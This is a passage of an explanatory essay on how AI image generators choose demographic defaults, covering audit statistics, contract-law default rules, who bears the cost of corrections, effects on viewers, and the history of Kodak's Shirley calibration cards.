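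Zheng and colleagues object to using the workforce as the automatic reference because it reflects who obtained a job, including the effects of discrimination and unequal access to training. An invented executive is not a sample of real executives and can be convincing in the job without matching the people who now hold it. The workforce makes sense as a reference when, for example, the purpose is to simulate a workforce. The weakness of equal shares is that they give each member of a small group more weight than each member of a large one. For general use, the researchers prefer the population of the country that the request names, with every resident counting equally. They present this as a choice that others can challenge.

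Their argument against automatically using the workforce as the reference is persuasive, but their alternative works best when a request names a country. The request "a doctor" doesn't name one, so an auditor who wants a population reference must first assume which country's population to use. OpenAI said it eventually wanted its pictures to reflect the user's location more closely, which would give each user a different reference. It also said its data did not suggest a single correct balance.

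The choice of reference has large effects in practice. Zheng and colleagues also compared how the six language models distributed race, religion and sexual orientation among characters in up to 11 countries, after telling the models to specify these attributes. When they replaced population figures with equal shares, between 12.8 and 40 percent of the comparisons switched between acceptable and unacceptable, over a range of tolerances. For race, they had usable population data for only five of the countries. Auditors who report distances from several references, and explain the purpose of each, let readers see how much the verdict depends on this choice.

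### Reporting the uncertainty

Chance alone makes repeated audits of the same system give different results. For a share p measured in n independent runs, the usual estimate of this variation is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The margin of error at the 95 percent level is about twice the standard error. For an evenly split default and 20 runs, it is 22 percentage points in either direction. It falls to about 10 points with 100 runs and 5 points with 400. Twenty runs are enough to detect a default of nearly all men, but not to distinguish an even split from a 60-40 split.

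The formula fails when every run gives the same value, because it then returns a margin of zero. If all 20 pictures show men, the chance of a picture showing a woman could still be 14 percent, since at that rate 20 men in a row would occur about 5 percent of the time.

These margins limit what an audit can enforce. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, a survey by Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), found that many studies measure distance from an ideal without setting an acceptable limit. The survey describes a 2023 study by Naik and Nushi in which only 8 of 43 occupations came within five percentage points of the American workforce. A generator that drew women exactly half the time would miss a 50 percent target by more than five points in about half of all audits with 20 runs. Reducing the margin of error to five points would take about 384 runs per request.

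Chance also raises total variation distance, because random differences in either direction add to it. Over 20 runs, a generator that was equally likely to produce each value would average a distance of 0.09 from equal shares with two possible values, and 0.22 with seven. Yin and colleagues estimate this effect by comparing random samples from the same model, then subtract it from the measured distance.

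The correction helps with ranking models but is not enough to prove that they differ. In a simulation with 64 pictures per model and no real difference between the models, tests based on the corrected distance still found a difference 56 percent of the time. That rate fell to 5.2 percent with a stricter method, which uses half of the pictures to identify which colours became more or less common and the other half to measure the size of those changes.

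A large number of pictures can also give false confidence. Entezami and colleagues generated 250 pictures with each model, but only ten for each prompt, and pictures from the same prompt tend to resemble each other. They are therefore weaker evidence about software engineering prompts in general than 250 pictures from 250 prompts would be. Yin and colleagues account for this resemblance by grouping pictures by kind of object and resampling whole groups when they calculate their margins of error.

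### Requests that should not vary

High entropy is good when the request is for "a doctor" but bad when it is for the founding fathers of the United States, who were all white men. In 2025, OpenAI therefore also tested requests whose context determines people's race or gender even though the user doesn't state it. The people in the pictures had the expected attributes 97 percent of the time with 4o image generation and 92 percent of the time with DALL-E 3.

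An obviously bad generator could score well on either test alone. One that assigned race and gender at random to everyone it drew would do very well on variety but produce the kind of pictures that led Google to suspend Gemini's images of people. One that drew a white man for every request would get the founding fathers right every time but fail the test for doctors. Reporting both scores makes it harder for a developer to improve one at the expense of the other.

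OpenAI said the new model had saturated the companion test, meaning the test had little room left to show improvement. OpenAI did not say how many requests or pictures the test used, so a reader cannot calculate a margin of error for the 97 percent.

The test also depends on someone deciding what the right answer is. That is easy for the founding fathers, but another of OpenAI's examples was "A stereotypical Indian person", and the expected appearance there is a matter of judgement. Many historical requests fit neither test well. Factory workers in Detroit in 1943 included men and women, Black and white, but not in the proportions of today's workforce. Measuring the default for such a request requires a historical reference distribution, and OpenAI's test covers only cases with a single expected answer.

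### Image audits since 2023

Two 2023 studies shaped much of this work. According to Gupta and Brown, Bianchi and colleagues found that DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion depicted occupations according to old stereotypes rather than today's workforce. Smith and colleagues report that, in the same study, the prompt "a person stealing" produced images of people with dark skin. Luccioni and colleagues examined about 150 occupations in Stable Diffusion and other models and found that the people shown were mostly white and male.

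Later versions of Stable Diffusion have not improved steadily. Gupta and Brown generated 2,000 pictures with each of four versions, covering ten occupations historically dominated by women and ten by men. The share of men was 77.0 percent in version 1.5, 77.3 percent in 2.1, 81.0 percent in SDXL and 70.1 percent in 3 Medium. Even in the occupations associated with women, 57.6 percent of the people were men. These models are several years old, but newer commercial systems can have equally strong defaults.

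| Audit | System | Requests for | Men (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balestri | GPT Image 1.5 | An unspecified person | 71 |
| Balestri | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | An unspecified person | 6 |
| *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* | Midjourney | 67 occupations | 74 |
| Entezami and colleagues | GPT Image 2 | Software engineering, one person | 93 |
| Entezami and colleagues | GPT Image 2 | Software engineering, groups | 52 |
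| Entezami and colleagues | Imagen 4 | Software engineering, one person | 76 |
| Entezami and colleagues | Imagen 4 | Software engineering, groups | 64 |

The rows come from different requests and labelling methods, so they can't be used to rank the systems. The Midjourney audit also used only one picture for each wording. That is enough to estimate an overall share, with a margin of about seven points, but it gives almost no information about a particular occupation.

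Entezami and colleagues found that women were 7 percent of the people GPT Image 2 pictured alone and 46 percent of those it pictured in groups. OpenAI had found a similar difference in 4o image generation the year before. Women receive about 24 percent of American bachelor's degrees in computer science, which is far above GPT Image 2's figure for single people and far below its figure for groups. Results for individual topics could be more extreme. In ten pictures each of a single person using AI, GPT Image 2 drew only men and Imagen 4 drew only women.

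Studies in other countries can reach different conclusions because they compare models with different statistics. *BAFIS* (2026) compared image models with German employment statistics and, unlike earlier comparisons with American data, did not find that the models exaggerated the imbalance between men and women. For technical and engineering jobs, all but one of the models drew a smaller share of men than in the German figures. This comparison is approximate because the occupations in the prompts did not exactly match the German categories. All of the models still strongly favoured white skin, with both English and German prompts.

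OpenAI's recent publications do not update its 2025 figures. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* report how often the systems block harmful pictures, but neither includes an evaluation of demographic defaults. Entezami and colleagues' results for GPT Image 2 may not hold for the 2.5 models, and finding out would require repeating the audit on them.

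## Who gains and who bears the cost of a default

An audit can show that a generator draws men for 90 percent of requests for a doctor, but not whether that is a good default. To judge that, we need to know whom the default saves trouble and whom it burdens. Legal scholars have studied a similar problem in contracts, which also leave things out.

### Default rules in contract law

A contract to ship a machine may state the price and the destination but not who pays if the machine arrives late. If the parties go to court over a delay, the judge needs a rule to fill the gap. This is called a default rule, and it applies only where the contract doesn't provide otherwise. A majoritarian default supplies the term most parties would have wanted, which saves them from having to write it down.

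Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989) that the law should sometimes supply a term the parties would not want. Such a term, which they called a penalty default, gives a party a reason to raise the subject and reveal what it knows. When an American sales contract omits the price, a court can supply a reasonable one, but a court generally won't enforce a contract that omits the quantity. The default quantity is in effect zero, so the parties state one themselves, which is far easier for them than it would be for a court later.

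Ayres and Gertner also discussed *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case from 1854. A carrier was late delivering a mill's broken crankshaft to the engineers who were to copy it, so the mill stood idle longer than necessary. The court did not make the carrier pay for the mill's lost profits, because the carrier had no reason to expect them. Under this rule, a customer who stands to lose an unusual amount has a reason to tell the carrier, who can then take more care or charge more.

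A chatbot follows a majoritarian default if it describes American unemployment insurance because most people who ask are American. It follows something like a penalty default if it gives no country's rules until the user names a country. But a penalty default works only on people who know something is missing, and a newcomer may not realise the answer depends on the country. Developers usually know more than users about what their models assume. By Ayres and Gertner's reasoning, developers should therefore perhaps bear the loss from an unstated assumption, so that they have a reason to state it.

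Some gaps have no solution that is best for everyone. Ben-Shahar (2009), in *A Bargaining Power Theory of Default Rules*, gives the example of a price missing from a contract, where one side's gain is the other's loss. He explores filling such gaps in favour of the party with more bargaining power, because that party would have negotiated better terms. Applied to generative models, this approach would favour developers, since users can rarely negotiate with them. It would give no weight to the people depicted, who aren't parties to the deal.

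Other theories start from consent. In *Democratic Defaults*, Stone describes accounts in which the law may use default rules to pursue other aims, as long as the parties stay free to set their own terms. Image models don't always give users that freedom. When Qwen-Image had a strong stereotyped default, nearly half of explicit requests for the opposite failed.

### How often people keep defaults

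A default matters more if people tend to leave it in place. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants. Preselecting an option shifted choices towards it by 0.68 standard deviations on average (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). If two options are equally attractive, an effect of that size means that about 63 percent of people choose whichever one is the default.

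That interval describes the average, and individual studies varied much more. White et al. (2021) note in *The Limits of Defaults* that real differences between the studies, rather than chance, accounted for 98 percent of the variation in the meta-analysis. Many studies found no effect or the opposite effect. In the experiments White et al. report, defaults influenced people more when they had to decide quickly, and little or not at all when they had more time.

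Research on defaults usually concerns visible options, such as a pension plan with a box already ticked. An image generator shows a finished picture without listing alternatives, so the figure of 0.68 may not apply to it. Users might keep a default more often because they don't notice there was a choice, or less often because they immediately see that the result is wrong. The findings on time suggest that a press officer with five minutes to finish a leaflet is more likely to keep whatever appears.

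### An example with 100 users

Suppose 100 people send the same request. Eighty want A, 20 want B, and everyone who gets the wrong output makes one correction. If the system gives A with probability q, the expected number of corrections is

80(1 − q) + 20q = 80 − 60q

The total falls as q rises, so always giving A has the lowest total of these policies. The table shows who makes the corrections. Its last row gives the total for asking every user, where c is the effort of answering a question as a fraction of the effort of making a correction.

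| Policy | Cost to the 80 who want A | Cost to the 20 who want B | Total | Cost per person, A | Cost per person, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| A 80 percent of the time | 16 | 16 | 32 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| A half of the time | 40 | 10 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ask everyone | 80c | 20c | 100c | c | c |

Suppose 80 of 100 users want A and 20 want B, and each makes one request and corrects the result if it is not what they wanted. A majoritarian default always gives A, which leads to the fewest corrections, 20, all made by the minority. If the model instead gives A 80 percent of the time, in proportion to demand, each group is expected to make 16 corrections. Because the minority is a quarter of the size of the majority, each of its members makes four times as many corrections on average. An even split gives everyone the same expected number of corrections but raises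 the total to 50, two and a half times the minimum.

Asking everyone beats always giving A only if 100c is less than 20, meaning that a question is less than 0.2 times as burdensome as a correction. If it is 0.1 times as burdensome, the total burden falls from 20 to 10, and everyone bears an equal share. The majority is slightly worse off because its members now answer a question they didn't need. This is the ask-or-proceed rule applied to a whole population, and the policy it favors can be better overall but worse for most users.

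The result can change if mistakes harm one group more than the other. Suppose a person who wants B and gets A loses as much as five corrections, perhaps by missing a deadline to claim a benefit. Always giving A then causes a total loss equal to 100 corrections, while always giving B causes a loss equal to 80, so the minority's choice becomes the better default. The two totals are equal when the loss per person is four times as large for the minority, because the majority has four times as many people.

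Repetition also matters. If each user sends ten such requests and always wants the same thing, always giving A means every member of the minority has to make ten corrections, for a total of 200. Asking everyone once and saving the answers is less trouble overall as long as a question is less trouble than two corrections, but the system then has to store something about each user.

### People outside the conversation

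The calculation so far includes only the people who make requests. Suppose 100 press officers each need a picture of a doctor for a leaflet. Thirty-two want a man, eight want a woman and 60 will use whatever appears.

If the generator always draws a man, the press officers make eight corrections, and 92 leaflets show men. If it draws women and men equally often, they make 20 corrections, and 62 leaflets show men. The even default requires 12 more corrections and puts a woman instead of a man on 30 leaflets. If each leaflet has 1,000 readers, 30,000 people see a picture of a female doctor instead of a male one.

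A developer that counts only corrections would choose to draw men every time. Neither the readers nor the doctors the picture is meant to represent can correct it. The default affects what readers see only because 60 of the 100 press officers had no preference. If all 100 had known what they wanted and corrected the results until they got it, the leaflets would have been the same under either default.

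A default can also harm the people depicted when a generator makes members of their group look too alike. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) generated 1,000 pictures for each of six racial groups with SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, and used software to score how similar the faces in each group were. White faces varied the most and Middle Eastern faces the least. In a small sample the researchers examined by eye, all the Middle Eastern men had beards. Training the model further on more varied photographs lowered the average similarity of the Middle Eastern faces from 0.61 to 0.41.

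### Whether skewed pictures change what viewers believe

A skewed picture does more harm if it changes how people think about real workers. One experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* tested this with Stable Diffusion pictures of financial managers, 85 percent of which showed white men. Participants saw six faces of different races and sexes and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They made 100 such choices, then saw the generated pictures for 1.5 seconds at a time, and then made 100 more choices.

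The share of choices that went to white men rose from 32.4 to 38.2 percent. In a control group that saw abstract patterns, it fell from 28.4 to 27.3 percent. The pictures therefore raised the share by about seven percentage points relative to the control group, or 0.46 standard deviations. With only 100 participants, the estimate is imprecise, and the true difference could plausibly be from one to 13 points.

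AlDahoul and colleagues asked people to estimate figures such as the percentage of American accountants who are men. Some first saw six generated pictures that all showed the stereotype, others saw six varied pictures, and a comparison group of 135 people saw none. Varied pictures lowered the estimates for all four topics tested. Stereotyped pictures raised them for three but had no significant effect on the fourth, the share of people in an occupation who are white. Telling participants that the pictures came from an artist instead of AI made no significant difference.

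The researchers describe lower estimates as less biased, but a lower estimate is not always more accurate. Their varied pictures of chefs, for example, showed one person from each of six racial groups, so 17 percent were white. Viewers who took that as evidence about American chefs could make less accurate estimates as a result.

Pictures can also influence whom people would hire. In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) showed 130 Americans what looked like search results for unfamiliar occupations, such as peruker, a maker of wigs. Some sets had nine men for every woman, and others had equal numbers. When asked whether a man or a woman was more likely to do the job, participants chose a woman 31 percent of the time after the male-dominated sets and 58 percent after the even ones. They then chose between a male and a female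 applicant, and the even sets raised the share who picked the woman by about 24 percentage points.

In a second experiment, sets of pictures showing mostly women shifted people's judgments towards women. The effect seems to follow whatever pattern the pictures show. It is probably larger for wig makers than it would be for doctors, about whom people already have firm ideas.

The effect is smaller with familiar occupations. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) had 423 Americans use Google to find either pictures or written descriptions of jobs, or of unrelated things such as apples. Participants then rated how strongly they associated each job with women or men, from 0 for no association to 1 for the strongest. The ratings averaged 0.06 higher after image searches than after text searches. People who searched for text gave much the same ratings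 as those who had looked up unrelated things, perhaps because a written description can omit a worker's sex.

*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) found that women look younger than men in online pictures of most kinds of work, although American census data show no systematic age difference. In an experiment with 459 participants, searching for pictures of occupations strengthened the association of women with youth and affected participants' hiring preferences. ChatGPT repeated the pattern in text, writing résumés in which women were younger and less experienced than men.

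Defaults can also disadvantage people whom a generator never depicted. Alvero and colleagues had three groups, totaling 570 Americans, assess applicants for a customer service job. Some profiles carried photographs of real people for one group, retouched versions of those photographs for another and generated faces for the third. All three groups also assessed the same 12 real applicants. Participants who saw generated faces would have interviewed 72.5 percent of these 12 applicants, compared with 77.4 percent among those who saw ordinary photographs. Retouched photographs had no such effect.

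That is about five fewer interviews for every 100 applicants, and it can affect applicants who have never used an image generator. But the researchers chose generated faces that people rated as very attractive (5.75 out of 7, compared with 2.99 for the real faces), so ordinary output would probably have a weaker effect.

People don't absorb every stereotype they see. *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (2026) compared biased statements from Google's autocomplete with accurate statements about gender that people had written. Participants who didn't know where the statements came from agreed more with the accurate ones. However, readers can't reject a picture of a male accountant in the same way, because it doesn't make a claim.

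These experiments make it likely that skewed pictures shift judgments in the short term, but they provide little evidence about the effects of years of exposure. Most measured the effect immediately. Guilbeault and colleagues found some effect three days after the image searches, but only on a test of unconscious bias, and they describe those results as suggestive.

### Rival standards for a good default

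A default that matches what the requester probably wants minimizes corrections, respects the requester, and takes the context of the request into account. However, it leaves the minority who want something else to make all the corrections, and it ignores the audience. This standard also offers little guidance when the requester has no preference, and a system that guesses one anyway may rely on a stereotype. Supporters can answer that such requesters lose nothing whichever value appears, so likely intent can settle the cases where a preference exists and a different standard can settle the rest.

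A default that mirrors the relevant population has the advantage of accuracy. If viewers treat pictures as evidence of who does a job, realistic proportions should leave them with realistic beliefs. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* offers some support from an unrelated task, in which people estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, even though they gave their own estimates before seeing its answer.

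Workforce figures reflect past discrimination, so Zheng and colleagues prefer pictures of workers to match a country's whole population. Those pictures don't show who does the job, so they lose much of the accuracy that made matching the workforce attractive.

A third approach is to depict a wide range of people regardless of the real proportions. Vlasceanu and Amodio's results suggest that this can weaken the assumption that a worker is a man, and it places little burden on requesters who have no preference. A product that returns several pictures can include both A and B, so that users choose instead of correcting. In the example of 100 users, this is better than always giving A if looking at the additional pictures takes less than 0.2 times the effort of a correction, the same limit as for asking a question.

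In the Gemini episode, a system added variety to requests whose context ruled it out. Limiting variety to attributes that the request and its context leave open would avoid that problem, but viewers could still draw false conclusions about real proportions. The invented people in such pictures aren't statistics, as defenders can say, but participants in AlDahoul and colleagues' study changed their estimates of real figures after seeing only six pictures.

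The case for localising defaults to the user is strongest for facts, such as the rules on unemployment insurance. For pictures of people, localising can reproduce local inequality. Vlasceanu and Amodio searched Google Images for "person" from 52 countries, in each country's main language. The results tended to include more men in countries with more gender inequality. Men made up about half of the results in Iceland and Finland, and about 90 percent in Hungary and Turkey. A developer can avoid this by using the user's location to decide which country's law to describe, but not to decide the sex of people in pictures.

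AlDahoul and colleagues built a version of SDXL that lets users set the mix of races and sexes instead of relying on a single standard. They trained 12 sets of adjustments, one for each combination of six races and two sexes, and the system picks among them at random in the chosen proportions. This gives requesters more control than a fixed default, but readers and the people depicted still have no say, and the developer still has to choose a mix for users who never open the settings.

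### The privacy cost of inferring who the user is

To match a user's intent or location without asking, a system has to infer something about that person. Suppose 80 of 100 users want A and 20 want B, and the system guesses correctly 90 percent of the time in both groups. It makes ten mistakes, eight for people who want A and two for people who want B. Always giving A would make 20 mistakes, all for people who want B. Guessing halves the number of mistakes and gives everyone the same chance of a wrong output.

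But the system has profiled 100 people to save those ten corrections, and 80 of them would have got what they wanted anyway. This is worthwhile only if the average user values the lost privacy at less than a tenth of a correction. Many people might accept that loss for their country, which websites can often work out from an internet connection, but fewer would accept it for their religion, health or sexual orientation.

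Inferring who users are can also expose them to worse treatment. Alvero and colleagues cite research in which language models judged speakers of African American English less favourably on employment and criminality, although the text never stated the speakers' race. A model that guesses users' identities from their writing could therefore give some of them worse answers instead of better-fitting ones. Asking users instead collects only the detail the answer needs, and they know what they have revealed.

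### What developers gain

Developers have their own reasons to prefer some defaults. The best documented is speed, which was one of OpenAI's reasons for launching DALL-E 3 without a second rewriting step. Clarifying questions also delay the result, but skipping them isn't always better for business. People in Zheng, Zheng and colleagues' experiment were more satisfied with an assistant that asked two questions first.

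Developers also gain from fewer complaints. A developer that tracks only corrections will prefer always giving A, because its data never show the burden on readers and the people depicted. Bad publicity creates a different incentive. Google suspended Gemini's images of people because of pictures that users posted online. A historically absurd picture is easy to share, but a tendency to draw doctors as men shows up only across many pictures. A developer that responds mainly to publicity may therefore fix the obvious mistake and leave the common skew.

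People can lose trust in AI outputs when they see evidence of skew. *GLEaN* (2026) showed people an image generator's biases either as portraits or as a table. Their average ratings of trust in AI outputs fell by 0.42 points in one format and 0.60 in the other. This gives developers a reason to correct skewed defaults, but also a reason not to publish measurements of them. OpenAI's system cards for its two latest image models contain no such measurements, though nothing in them indicates why.

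Legal risk is another plausible motive. A general answer with a warning to check local rules is less likely to mislead someone than specific advice about the wrong country, and a company that never infers a user's health can't leak or misuse that inference. But when OpenAI and Google explained the defaults in DALL-E 3 and Gemini, they gave reasons such as variety and user experience, not liability. Without internal documents or testimony, we can only guess whether a developer chose a default to protect itself.

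Generated faces show how hard it is to infer a developer's motive from a model's output. In Alvero and colleagues' main human comparison, people rated the faces from all 23 generators as more attractive than photographs of real people. Developers may benefit, since customers probably like attractive pictures, but the same result could arise unintentionally if raters preferred better-looking faces during training. The researchers couldn't separate the effects of training data, filtering and preference training, because new versions of a model often change all three at once. The instructions companies gave their raters, and a comparison of the same model before and after preference training, would be better evidence of what the developers wanted.

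## How photography's reference skin tone was set, contested and revised

Colour photography had a standard skin tone long before image generators did. Laboratories adjusted their printers using a reference picture that workers called a Shirley card, and for decades Kodak's version showed a white woman. The card guided only one step in making a photograph, though popular accounts often blame it for pictures in which dark-skinned people's features were lost.

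### How a laboratory calibrated its printer

In the early 1950s, Kodak sold almost all the colour film in the United States, and the price included processing and printing. The federal government moved to break up this monopoly in 1954, according to GBH (2014). Kodak agreed to charge for film alone, and it developed a small printer, the S5, for independent laboratories. Ray DeMoulin, who then ran Kodak's photo technology division, recalled that the company also sent each laboratory a kit for matching its prints to Kodak's.

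The procedure had six steps:

1. Kodak photographed a model in a studio and sent the laboratory a negative and a finished print of the same picture.
2. The laboratory developed the negative, if Kodak had not already done so, and printed it on its own machine.
3. A technician compared the new print with Kodak's.
4. If they differed, the technician adjusted the printer's filters or exposure and tried again until they matched.
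5. The technician repeated the test with negatives of the same scene that had received too little or too much light.
6. The laboratory printed its customers' pictures with the resulting settings.

The filters control how much red, green and blue light reaches the paper. Green light produces magenta dye, which counteracts green, so a print that looks too green needs more green light.

The fifth step shows whether the printer can also handle pictures with exposure errors. A photography forum member explained in *Kodak Film Calibration* that technicians matched the "normal" negative first and then the others, most of which were underexposed or overexposed by two stops. A stop is a doubling or halving of the light. One Kodak data sheet lists a set of five such negatives, from "very under" to "very over".

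A face was useful in the reference picture but not essential. *Standard Negative and Color Printing*, a US Army training text, explains that sunsets and flowers make poor test subjects because they look pleasing in a wide range of colours. People notice small colour errors in a face much more easily, but the text recommends a grey card that reflects 18 percent of the light as the best test.

Kodak used the same approach for motion pictures. Its 1992 guide *Using LAD to Set Up an Electronic Color Analyzer and Printing Control* tells technicians to match a grey patch and then check that the model's skin looks natural. According to another Kodak guide, the patch reproduced a neutral grey that reflected 16 percent of the light.

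The model's skin tone affected the settings because laboratories could not match Kodak's print exactly at every level of brightness, and technicians often judged the match by her face. "If Shirley looked good, everything else was OK," a laboratory worker told GBH. With a card that showed only light skin, technicians could easily miss errors in darker tones.

The Army text also advises that the standard negative be typical of most negatives a laboratory prints. As with a majoritarian default in contract law, the errors then fall on customers whose pictures are not typical.

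### Film, exposure and printing

Three separate things determine how a face looks in a print, and a new reference card can improve only one of them.

| Stage | Who controls it | What can go wrong with dark skin | Would a better card help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film emulsion, the light-sensitive coating | Manufacturer | The film records too little difference between dark tones | No |
| Exposure of the scene | Photographer | Too little light from the face reaches the film | No |
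| Printer calibration | Laboratory | Nobody notices errors in the darker tones | Yes |

If one face reflects 36 percent of the light that falls on it and another reflects 9 percent, the lighter face sends four times as much light to the camera, a difference of two stops (log₂ 4 = 2). An 18 percent grey card falls between them, one stop from each.

Both faces vary in tone, because cheeks catch the light and eye sockets lie in shadow. The table shows these tones as percentages on the same scale, assuming that each face ranges from one stop above its average to two stops below.

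| Subject | Darkest detail | Brightest detail | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter face | 9 | 72 | 3 stops |
| Darker face | 2.25 | 18 | 3 stops |
| Both together | 2.25 | 72 | 5 stops |

If the film and paper together can show detail over four stops, either face fits comfortably on its own, but the two together do not. A photographer who keeps all of the lighter face can show tones from 72 down to 4.5 percent, so the darker face loses the lowest of its three stops, which contains the shadows that shape the eyes and jaw. One more stop of exposure would recover those shadows but wash out the brightest parts of the lighter face.

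The printer cannot recover detail that is missing from the negative. It can only lighten or darken the whole picture. On Kodak's motion-picture system, an operator could correct one stop of underexposure with seven steps of printer light, but the correction applied to everybody in the frame. Colour negative film also tolerated about two stops of overexposure but only one of underexposure, so mistakes with dark subjects did more damage.

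These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a photographer could take good portraits of two children separately and fail when they sat together, and how careless exposure could spoil a portrait of one child. The 99% Invisible podcast episode *Shirley Cards* describes picture day at a Catholic school in Los Angeles in the 1970s. Ibarionex Perello, a former pupil who became a photographer, thinks the school's photographer took one light reading and used it for every child. Pupils with lighter skin looked like themselves in the portraits, but the faces of pupils with darker skin lost much of their detail.

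A careful lab could sometimes improve such a picture by adjusting the print, provided the negative held enough detail. Most one-hour labs did not, because they competed on speed and price. Wessling points out in *The “Shirley Card” Legacy* that calibrating the machine took no account of the light in a scene or who was in it. She contrasts this with a studio in Bristol where the artist Peter Fraser adjusted the colour of each print by hand for photographers such as Martin Parr.

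### The women on the cards

Much of the published history comes from Lorna Roth, a communications scholar at Concordia University in Montreal. In *Looking at Shirley, the Ultimate Norm* (2009), she attributed the poor rendering of darker skin to a light-skin bias in both colour film and digital cameras. She retold the story in *A Matter of Skin* (2016) for the Brazilian photography magazine ZUM.

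Roth's interest began in 1995, when an acquaintance who had bought a Kodak photo-processing laboratory complained that darker skin came out muddy, ashen or nearly black whatever settings he tried. Kodak's documentation did not mention that skin tones vary, so he and other laboratory owners had to learn by trial and error.

The documentation included a Shirley card. It showed a light-skinned woman in high-contrast clothing beside colour charts and a grey scale, and often had the word "normal" printed on it. The name probably came from the first model, whom GBH identifies as Shirley Page, a studio model for Kodak's new products. Later models were also called Shirley, whatever their real names, and for many years all of them were white.

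In a set of control negatives, "normal" meant a correct exposure, as opposed to one that was too dark or too light, and the word may have reached the cards this way. Roth's objection still holds, whether or not Kodak intended the label to describe white skin. A technician who saw "normal" beside one white woman after another had no comparable standard for anyone else, so white skin was the default.

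Television and film had similar references. Jan Kasoff, a former NBC camera operator, told Roth that engineers finished adjusting studio cameras by having a "Colour Girl", who was always white, stand in front of them. Film laboratories spliced reference pictures of women into the strip at the start of a film and called the women "China Girls", apparently after porcelain.

The practice was also wider than Kodak and older than colour film. In *The Rainbow's Gravity*, the historian Kirsty Sinclair Dootson examines colour technologies in Britain from the synthetic pigments of the 1850s to colour television. According to *Colour saturation*, Purdon's (2023) review of the book, Dootson found that makers repeatedly tested the accuracy of a process on skin, nearly always white skin. This supports Roth's account of a general habit but cannot show why Kodak made a particular decision.

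### Complaints, chocolate and furniture

Kodak had a contract for school graduation photographs in Rochester, New York, where it was headquartered. In the 1950s, these pictures increasingly showed Black and white children together, and some parents complained about the results. Cho's *Darkroom Material* quotes Roth's 2009 description of group portraits that showed detail in white children's faces but lost the contours of darker faces, except for the eyes and teeth.

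Kodak discussed these complaints, but its executives told Roth that business customers prompted the change. In the mid-1960s and 1970s, a chocolate company complained that its advertisements did not show the difference between dark, bittersweet and milk chocolate. Furniture manufacturers complained that customers could not tell different woods and stains apart. Both wanted film that distinguished shades of brown, which would also help in photographing brown skin.

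Earl Kage, a former manager of Kodak's research studios, told Roth that, as far as he knew, it was "never Black flesh that was addressed as a serious problem". Kodak also wanted to sell more film in Japan, where its rival Fuji dominated, and in the rest of the world.

In the early 1980s, Kodak introduced Vericolor III, a professional portrait film that could handle a white wedding dress and a black tuxedo in the same picture. A consumer film, Gold Max, followed in the 1990s. Richard Wien, who managed the research laboratory behind both, described Gold Max as able to photograph "the details of a dark horse in low light". Roth suspects that the phrase was a coded way to advertise better pictures of dark skin without admitting that earlier films had photographed it badly.

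In 1996 and 1997, Kodak produced two reference cards that each showed a Black, a white and an Asian woman. The cards were slow to circulate, probably because laboratories were used to their old ones. Roth also notes that all three women had rather pale complexions. The cards therefore represented more groups but covered little more of the range of human skin tones, and a technician who matched all three faces would still have no check on a face as dark as the 9 percent example.

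Television engineers tried using separate colour settings for different skin tones. When the American actress Whoopi Goldberg, who has dark skin, and the interviewer Barbara Walters, who had pale skin, appeared together, one setting did not suit both, so for a while a crew had to film each woman with a separate camera and combine the pictures in the control room. In the early 1990s, a team at the Dutch company Philips, working with Ikegami in Japan, built a prototype camera that stored two skin tone standards, one for darker and one for lighter skin. This avoided adjusting every face towards a single target, but engineers still had to choose the two targets.

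### How strong the evidence is

The sources agree on the general order of events and disagree on many of the dates.

| Event | Dates given |
|---|---|
| First Shirley card | 1940s (ZUM); mid-1950s (GBH) |
| Gold Max film | Late 1970s (Cho); 1990s (ZUM) |
| Kodak tests with Black models | 1970s (GBH) |
| Cards with three women | 1996 and 1997 (ZUM) |

DeMoulin connects the cards to the S5 printer, which makes the 1950s a more plausible date for the cards that independent laboratories received, though Kodak could have used similar pictures internally before then. Wien's 1997 description of Gold Max fits a launch in the 1990s much better than one in the 1970s.

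Kodak's motives are harder to establish. Roth began her research two or three decades after the chocolate and furniture complaints, so she had to rely on what executives remembered. Their account is more credible because they had little reason to invent a story in which their company responded to chocolate makers and not to Black parents. But people can remember a striking anecdote and forget duller causes, such as gradual improvements in film chemistry or the demands of wedding photographers.

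GBH and the podcast 99% Invisible both interviewed Roth for their later retellings, and the podcast took Kage's remark from her. Their agreement with her about the film's bias is therefore not independent confirmation, but GBH's interviews with DeMoulin and another Kodak employee, Jim Lyon, do add separate testimony.

Lyon, who joined Kodak's photo technology division in the 1970s, told GBH that the company recognised the problem with all-white cards and that he began using Black models heavily in tests. He said the practice "caught on very quickly" because he and his colleagues wanted film that reproduced everyone's skin properly. His account is hard to reconcile with the view that Kodak thought only about chocolate and furniture.

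Other former staff recall something similar. In *Kodak's Shirley*, Brown asked members of the Photrio forum whether they remembered one of the models. Bob Shanebrook, who has written about how Kodak made film, replied that the cards eventually included people with a range of skin tones. Another member recalled that Kodak's testers chose a freckled redhead, a brunette from central Europe and an African American woman, and also photographed Asian subjects. Neither gave a clear date, so it is unclear whether Kodak began using this range of models before or after parents complained.

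These accounts can all be partly true. Kodak could have tested film on several skin types in its own studios while still sending laboratories a picture of one white woman. Testing a product on a wide range of people does not guarantee that its standard settings suit them.

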